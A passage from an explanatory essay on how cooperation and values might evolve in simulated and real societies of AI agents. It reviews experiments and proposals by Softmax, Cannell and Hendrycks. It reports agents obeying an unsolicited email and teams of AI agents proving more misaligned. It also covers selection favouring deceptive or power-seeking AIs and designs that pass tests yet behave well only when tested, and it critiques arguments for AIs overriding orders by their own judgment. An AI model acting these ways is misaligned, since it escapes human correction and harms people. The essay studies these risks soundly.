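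Encouraging creativity in the prompt was enough to devastate the population, because agents wrote artifacts and neglected food and reproduction. Agents with plentiful food were more aggressive and territorial than agents in the standard world.

Agents that couldn't read artifacts were less altruistic, divided work less and had the highest rate of aggression, so shared records seem to support cooperation. Yet their populations lasted longest, perhaps because agents had less to process. They also had the most cultural norms per community. The researchers infer that norms can spread through messages alone. But the norms may not have had to spread, because every agent used a model that had already learned them.

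In the standard world, the longest chain of artifacts that built on earlier ones averaged 175 links. In one case, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to an energy-sharing protocol and a detailed master plan. In the world with plentiful food, the longest chains averaged 102 links, but populations lasted only a quarter as long as in the standard world. Most artifacts had a novelty score of zero, and in the standard world only 0.21 percent reached the highest range. The chains are good evidence that agents reuse and extend each other's texts. They are weaker evidence of cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that helps later generations, because populations survived longer without access to the texts.

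### Six agents on the open internet

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) gave six agents access to the real internet for about twelve weeks. Each had a lasting memory, files about its identity that it could rewrite, and a budget that its activity used up. The agents didn't reproduce, and the study had no comparison group, so it is a set of observations.

One agent, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The agents then began to record how much they trusted each contact. When one of them exposed a fraudulent job marketplace, the others got a warning. The agents also built a "web of trust," in which they vouch for each other by signing records of each other's memories. The web of trust is an established idea in computer security, so they may have applied it from their training.

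On day 85, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by another agent, sami. This was a third of the $15 daily allowance that the researchers had introduced because no agent earned enough to keep running.

The software's original instructions told agents that they had no independent goals and shouldn't pursue self-preservation. In late April, partway through the study, the researchers removed those statements and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. Self-initiated messages then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate emergence from the effects of this change. They observed no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but people monitored the agents throughout and could stop any of them.

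### Separating inherited from emergent cooperation

A better test would combine the donation game with Pilgrim and colleagues' random removal. All versions would use the same model and many runs, and would differ only in how each generation gets its strategies. The last column gives invented results to show how to read them:

| Version | What can affect giving | Share given in generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
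| New agents get no advice | What the model brings with it | 50% |
| New agents rewrite advice from random survivors | The same, plus rewriting | 70% |
| New agents rewrite advice from the richest survivors | The same, plus selection | 80% |

With these numbers, giving would rise from 50 to 80 percent in the last version, with 20 of the 30 points coming from the way the model rewrites advice and 10 from selection. An experimenter who ran only that version might credit selection with all 30.

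The advice would have to leave out the survivors' scores. In the original experiment, new agents saw the scores and knew that the advice came from the best performers, so they could choose whom to imitate. If the scores were included, there would be some selection even when the survivors were chosen at random.

To find out whether agents merely recognize the game, researchers could describe it in unfamiliar terms and change the payoffs so that the recipient gets only half of what the giver loses. Giving would then make the group poorer. Agents that still gave generously would be following a habit that doesn't suit the new payoffs. Vallinder and Hughes varied the payoffs, but recipients always got at least 1.5 times the gift, so giving always benefited the group.

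Comparing a model before and after its training on human ratings would show how much of its generosity comes from that training. The amounts given are easy to count, so this test doesn't need a model as a judge. When researchers do need a model to label altruism or novelty, they can compare its labels with human assessments, as *TerraLingua* did.

Even a clear result would show only how text evolves. In the market experiment, the evolved prompts got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write out more of its work, but the model could already do the arithmetic, and without those prompts it would behave as it had before. To learn whether interacting in a group can change the model itself, researchers would have to train its weights on those interactions. They could then test the model alone, without advice or memories, as Köster and colleagues did when they put their agents in an empty room with a single berry.

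## What the record predicts for growing AI values in simulated societies

A developmental approach to AI values would train the network itself in a society of other agents, instead of changing only the text it receives. The company Softmax hopes that agents who depend on each other will come to share goals. The researcher Jacob Cannell wants engineers to build altruism into agents and test it in simulated societies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects competition among AIs to favor selfish ones.

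### Organic alignment

Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch and briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, started Softmax with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin. The company's mission statement, *Align to flourish* (2025), defines alignment between individuals as sharing fundamental goals. It uses the term "organic alignment" for cases where individuals who depend on each other adopt their group's flourishing as a common goal. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do different work but share the goal of keeping the organism healthy.

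Softmax trains agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds. It first aims to get agents to align with each other in small groups. If that works, each group will act as a larger agent, and the larger agents will learn to align with each other. Softmax would repeat this cycle until the agents are capable enough for organic alignment with humans.

The company contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which an AI follows rules or a person's orders. Hierarchical alignment fails when the rules or the person in charge are wrong, which becomes more likely as the AI becomes smarter than the people who set the rules or give the orders. It therefore works best when the AI is weak, which is when people need it least.

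Shear gives further reasons in a podcast interview, Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* (2025). An AI that does whatever its user wants will help a terrorist make sarin. Written rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee, and they give those writers great power. Shear prefers the example of soldiers who follow orders because they care about their country, and who would choose the country over their orders if the two conflicted.

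These are good arguments against complete obedience, but an AI that acts on its own judgment can be wrong too, and people would have less power to overrule it. Softmax answers that smarter agents get better at aligning themselves. This is true only of agents that already want to stay aligned with the group, and the training would have to produce that desire.

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) explains why Softmax doesn't think human text is enough to produce it. The title refers to a poll in which everyone presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red survive. In a group of 100, everyone lives if all press red or if 51 press blue, but if 49 press blue, those 49 die. Language models that answered quickly often chose blue. Models that reasoned at length more often chose red, usually because red is safe whatever the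 others do.

Agarwal warns that the results aren't conclusive, since small changes in wording can change a model's answer. The proposed explanation is that quick answers repeat habits absorbed from human text, while longer reasoning reflects training on math and code. Agarwal wants a third kind of training, "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution," in which agents bargain, build reputations and repair trust. It would reward agents for finding ways to cooperate that last even when they have incentives to defect.

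In October 2026, Bloomin and Shear added two essays to Softmax's *Essays and research*. *Origins of Trust* assumes that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and distinguishes two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* surveys the main approaches, including what each assumes and where it is weakest.

### Engineered altruism in sealed worlds

Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes using simulated societies to test altruism that engineers have designed into AI, rather than to produce it. "LOVE" stands for learning others' values or empowerment, and a "simbox" is a sealed simulation. Cannell thinks that advanced AI will resemble the brain, so engineers can copy the mechanisms that make people care about each other, improve on them, and test the results in simboxes.

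Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. An agent that can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has three bits of empowerment, and one that can choose between two has one bit. Cannell expects capable agents to start by increasing their own empowerment, which gives them a reason to explore when other rewards are rare. By the time they mature, they should be increasing others' empowerment instead.

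To make this switch, an agent has to know what others want and care about it. Cannell thinks an agent that lives among others will learn what they want anyway, because it has to predict them. The hard part is connecting this knowledge to the agent's goals, because nobody can tell in advance where in the network the knowledge will develop.

Cannell's solution is a simple built-in circuit that reacts to rough signs of what another agent feels or wants. The part of the network that has learned to represent the same thing accurately will tend to be active at the same times, so the system can find it and connect it to the agent's goals. A chick imprints on its mother in a similar way, and imprints on a person instead if that is the first thing it sees. Unlike evolution, engineers could also locate the right circuit in one trained agent and reuse it in others.

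The agents would grow up in fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology. They wouldn't know about computers or simulations, and their religions wouldn't promise rewards after death for kindness, because that would give selfish agents a reason to behave well. Human judges would score the agents and could inspect their thoughts, but the scores would never enter the simulation, so agents couldn't learn to please the judges. In the final test, an agent that had won power over its world would have to choose between ruling it alone and giving up its life to resurrect everyone else.

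Cannell calls the balance between selfish learning and altruism the central difficulty, and expects alignment scores to fluctuate as agents develop. An altruistic adult may once have been a selfish child, so a low early score might be weak evidence about the design.

### Competition among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet the conditions for natural selection. Developers build many different systems, new systems keep features of earlier ones, and the systems that earn money or win conflicts become more common. Competing companies and armed forces will rely on whichever systems get results, including systems that deceive people or seek power.

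Hendrycks also doubts that the ways altruism can evolve would protect people. For example, AIs will be more similar to each other than to humans, so selection for helping relatives would favor AIs that help other AIs. He recommends designing AIs' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do, and creating institutions that encourage cooperation.

Softmax and Hendrycks use the same biology, but Softmax compares AIs to cells, which live or die with their body, while Hendrycks compares them to rival firms, which can profit from each other's failure. Which comparison fits better depends on how people decide which AIs to copy, keep or delete.

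### Helping a copy and helping a person

Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping when relatedness times the recipient's benefit (*rb*) exceeds the helper's loss. Suppose an act reduces an AI system's fitness by 10 units and gives the recipient a benefit of 15. If the recipient is an identical copy, relatedness is 1 and *rb* is 15, which exceeds the loss of 10. If the recipient is a person, relatedness is 0 and *rb* is 0. Selection would favor a system that helps its copies and refuses to help people, even though both would benefit equally.

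A designer can change this result by changing what makes a system successful:

| What determines a system's success | Effect of helping a copy | Effect of helping a person |
|---|---|---|
| How many copies its type leaves | 15 − 10 = 5 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| The joint score of helper and recipient | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Its own score plus 0.7 times the recipient's gain | 10.5 − 10 = 0.5 | 10.5 − 10 = 0.5 |

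In the last row, the weight of 0.7 takes the place of relatedness, and helping is worthwhile if the weight exceeds two thirds. But selection can remove the weight unless the designer protects it, as Wang and colleagues found when they selected each agent by its own score.

Reciprocity can also make helping people worthwhile. Suppose the person plays tit for tat and can return help of the same value. If another meeting follows each one with probability *w*, an AI that always helps earns an average total of 5/(1 − *w*), while one that never helps earns 15 once. Helping earns more if *w* exceeds two thirds, which is when the two meet more than three times on average.

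But if the person's help is worth only 11 to the AI, the relationship has to last more than 11 meetings. If it is worth less than 10, no relationship is long enough. So reciprocity protects people only while their help is worth more to an AI than what the AI gives up to help them. Hendrycks has a similar worry, because more capable AIs will need less from humans.

Treating copies as having a relatedness of 1 makes sense only if the population contains several types and copies interact mostly with their own type. If every agent runs on the same model, interacting agents are no more alike than two drawn at random, and selection has no inherited differences to act on.

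The comparison also fails under gradient training, which changes a network's weights to increase its reward. Suppose two copies of a network play one round, neither copy's choice affects the other's, and each is rewarded only for its own gains. Helping lowers a copy's reward by 10 and raises its partner's by 15, so training makes both copies less likely to help, although each would gain 5 if both did. If each copy instead receives half of the pair's total gains, helping raises its reward by 2.5 and becomes more likely. The same would happen if the partner were a person whose gains counted toward the total.

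Copies might still cooperate by reasoning that they will all make the same choice. Agarwal lists this reasoning among the ways to think about the button poll. This kind of cooperation depends on how an agent reasons, whereas Hamilton's rule applies even to agents that don't reason.

### Agents scored together

The record most directly predicts that agents in a simulated society will help those whose success counts toward their own. Unrelated robots in Lausanne did this when researchers selected whole colonies. Softmax makes a similar prediction when it names mutual interdependence as a condition for organic alignment. The stricter claim that living together won't be enough to make agents help each other if they succeed or fail separately is an inference from the simulations.

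Softmax's biological examples mostly involve relatives. The cells of a body descend from one cell, and ants in a colony are usually close kin. Human teams and nations are better examples for AI, because they include unrelated people who cooperate through reputation, exchange and institutions. If Softmax's agents are to cooperate like people, their success in their simulated worlds will need to depend on those things too.

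Researchers could refute the stricter claim by training agents on their individual scores, with random partners and without reputations, punishment or repeated meetings. If the agents learned to help others even when it lowered their own scores, and kept doing so across many runs, then living together would be enough to produce helping. The agents would have to start with random networks, since a language model might already tend to help before the experiment began.

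### Newcomers to the group

Cooperation may also not extend beyond the group. Agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model mostly helped only neighbors that shared their tag, and prosocial learning agents did poorly with unfamiliar partners. Softmax plans to bring humans in after AIs have formed groups among themselves. These results suggest that this order is risky, because people would arrive as outsiders.

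Shear said on the Complex Systems podcast that there can't be a universally aligned AI, because alignment is always with someone in particular. In his view, an AI would instead care about the people closest to it and, through them, about its neighborhood, its city and eventually humanity. Many people come to care about strangers this way, but people also fight wars for their own groups. In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism within a group can spread together with hostility to outsiders.

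Agarwal also argues that people have to treat AIs as members of the group, because AIs treated as slaves will correctly conclude that they don't belong. Membership may be necessary, but it doesn't make people useful to the AIs. He acknowledges this danger, writing that humans may one day be the "vulnerable cooperators" in a button poll.

AIs that cooperate within a group can also behave worse toward everyone else. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, compared single models with teams of aligned models on 12 tasks set in a consultancy and a software team. The teams produced more useful solutions but were more misaligned. The study doesn't test Softmax's plan, because these models hadn't grown up in groups, but it is evidence against assuming that a group will be aligned because its members are.

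To test the prediction directly, researchers could raise agents only with each other, then introduce visibly different newcomers who need help and can't return it. The prediction would be wrong if the agents helped newcomers as much as old companions when both required the same sacrifice, and kept doing so as training continued. Researchers could also raise a second population that includes such members from the start, to see whether it matters when the agents first meet them.

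### Cheaters and immune systems

Cheaters tend to appear in worlds with shared resources, as the 27-instruction programs did in Tierra, unless cheating puts the cheater at a disadvantage or someone polices it. Softmax's Shear partly agrees. He accepts that some AIs will go wrong and that a society of AIs needs something like an immune system, and he compares failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups. But he told Complex Systems that "the real system is care," and that police and immune systems only catch exceptions, since most people don't want to be criminals and most cells don't become cancerous.

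Care has to be very reliable in the society Shear describes, which could include hundreds of millions or billions of AIs. If each of 100 million AIs had a one-in-a-million chance per year of turning against the others, about 100 would do so every year. Shear replies that many other AIs would remain to deal with them. This would work if each failure stayed small, as happens with most abnormal cells, but a single AI that could copy itself quickly or build a weapon might do too much damage before the others stopped it.

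The comparison with cancer also omits that bodies evolved their defenses through selection among a huge number of animals, in which those that died young from cancer left fewer offspring. There is only one human civilization, so control of AIs can't improve through selection among civilizations. Researchers could imitate that selection by running thousands of simulated societies and keeping the designs that kept cheaters in check. But the resulting defenses would be suited to the cheaters that arose in simulation, and new cheaters might get around them, as Tierra's parasites sometimes got around the defenses of resistant hosts.

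An immune system is also a form of control. Softmax could reasonably distinguish control by many peers from control by a single authority, but organic and hierarchical alignment would then differ less than its mission statement suggests. Agarwal is more cautious and warns that AIs competing in groups might get better at defecting and hiding their motives.

Stealing usually stayed rare in the Z80 worlds, which already rules out the simplest version of this prediction. The prediction should therefore apply only where cheaters gain offspring or reward, not just energy. It would fail if cheaters stayed rare in large populations over long runs, even though cheating increased their reward or number of offspring and nobody could detect or exclude them.

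### What tests select

Cannell keeps the judges' scores out of the simulation so that agents can't learn from them during their lives, but engineers would still use the scores to decide which designs to keep. Ofria's digital organisms showed that selection can adapt a population to a test without any individual learning from it.

Suppose engineers compare 100 designs. Ten produce agents that help others everywhere, and five produce agents that help only under conditions found in the simbox. Each of these 15 has a 90 percent chance of passing a test. The other 85 designs are selfish and have a 10 percent chance of passing. The expected numbers left are:

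| Design | At first | After one test | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps everywhere | 10 | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| Helps only in the simbox | 5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Selfish | 85 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With these invented numbers, testing works well against the selfish designs. But a third of the designs left after three tests help only in the simbox, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce that share, because these designs pass as often as designs that also help outside it. Ofria's case and similar ones suggest that tests favor the ability to pass the tests, though Cannell's safeguards are meant to prevent such cases.

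Inspecting an agent's thoughts could be useful to the judges if it reveals why the agent helped. But the judges test designs more than individual agents, and Cannell expects to train the final system again outside the simbox. The system that people use would therefore learn in a different world from the agents that passed. An altruistic circuit that connected to the right part of the network in a fantasy village might connect to a different part on the internet, much as a chick can imprint on a person instead of its mother.

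The plan is also hard to apply to current language models. Cannell advises against putting an AI that has read much of the internet into a simbox, because it might recognize the simulation and spoil the test. Li and colleagues' results suggest that language models can often tell tests from real use. To build an agent without knowledge from the internet, engineers would have to give up ordinary pretraining and most of what it teaches a model about people.

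Researchers could check this prediction by selecting one set of designs on sealed tests for many rounds and another at random for the same number of rounds. They would then compare how each set behaves in the tests and in real use, without announcing either. If the gap between test behavior and real-use behavior is no wider in the designs selected on tests than in those selected at random, passing the test is a better sign of good behavior than Ofria's case suggests.

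### Values from a small world

A closed world probably produces a limited range of values, just as hide-and-seek and Avida produced a limited range of skills, though this step from skills to values is an inference. If nobody in a simulated society is ever weak, old or unable to retaliate, its agents have no chance to learn how to treat such people.

Softmax recognizes the need for variety and wants agents to learn in an open-ended environment, through a process as powerful as evolution or culture. Researchers in artificial life have been trying to build such a world for decades. Even in Geb, nobody could say what the later agents were doing, which would be a serious problem if their adaptations were values. Cannell would have human writers and language models create the worlds, which adds variety, but the new situations would come from human culture and not from the society itself.

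A limited range matters more if values have to keep changing. Agarwal points out that a century ago many people thought it was obvious that good parents beat their children. He concludes that an AI has to keep updating along with the people around it. Shear agrees that a frozen model can't stay aligned, but he told Complex Systems that nobody knows how to keep a network learning indefinitely, because it eventually loses what it has learned or settles into one rigid pattern. He would instead let AIs age and raise successors.

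To test this, researchers could raise some agents in a small world and others in a varied one, then give both groups unfamiliar problems, such as how to divide something with a partner who can't take part in the decision. If both groups did equally well, the prediction about the size of the world would be wrong. The researchers would also have to stop rewarding good behavior during the test, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an agent held a value or was following a strategy that earned rewards.

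### Does the comparison carry over?

Most of the evidence comes from organisms that reproduce, and a network trained by gradient learning leaves no offspring. This weakens any prediction that depends on kinship, as the example with two copies showed. But the other predictions need only a process that makes successful behavior more common. Learning agents also exploited errors in simulated physics, cooperated poorly with strangers, and ran out of new strategies. Developers also apply selection in the ordinary sense when they choose which trained models to keep and build on.

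Pretrained models already have human concepts of fairness and harm, so simulations that start with random networks may underestimate how easily such models cooperate. But an agent can know what fairness is without being fair, a distinction that Cannell's plan also relies on. Selection for something else can also weaken a pretrained model's existing tendencies, as it weakened accuracy in Pilgrim and colleagues' market when output cost money. The button poll is much weaker evidence that training in formal reasoning might similarly reduce cooperation.

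A more hopeful objection is that developers, unlike natural selection, can choose what to reward and at which level. They could score AIs and people as a team, which turned a loss into a gain in the example with costs of 10 and benefits of 15. The robot experiments support this, since changing only the level of selection changed what evolved.

This is a strong reply to Hendrycks inside a laboratory, but outside it, customers, investors and rival companies also decide which systems spread. They may prefer a system that serves its owner at others' expense. A developer who rewards an AI for the good of everyone it affects can lose business to one who doesn't, which is itself a social dilemma. Changing how a single AI learns leaves this problem in place, but Hendrycks's proposal for institutions that reward cooperation addresses it.

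Evolution might also be too slow to matter. Suppose a selfish variant makes up 1 percent of systems and leaves 10 percent more copies per generation than the rest. It would take about 48 generations to make up half the population. If a generation is a new model every six months, that is 24 years, long enough for developers to notice and intervene. If a generation is a set of instructions that agents rewrite and pass on every day, it is seven weeks. Selection is therefore likely to affect prompts, memories and shared notes long before it changes the models themselves much, unless developers build fast selection into training, as a simulated society would.
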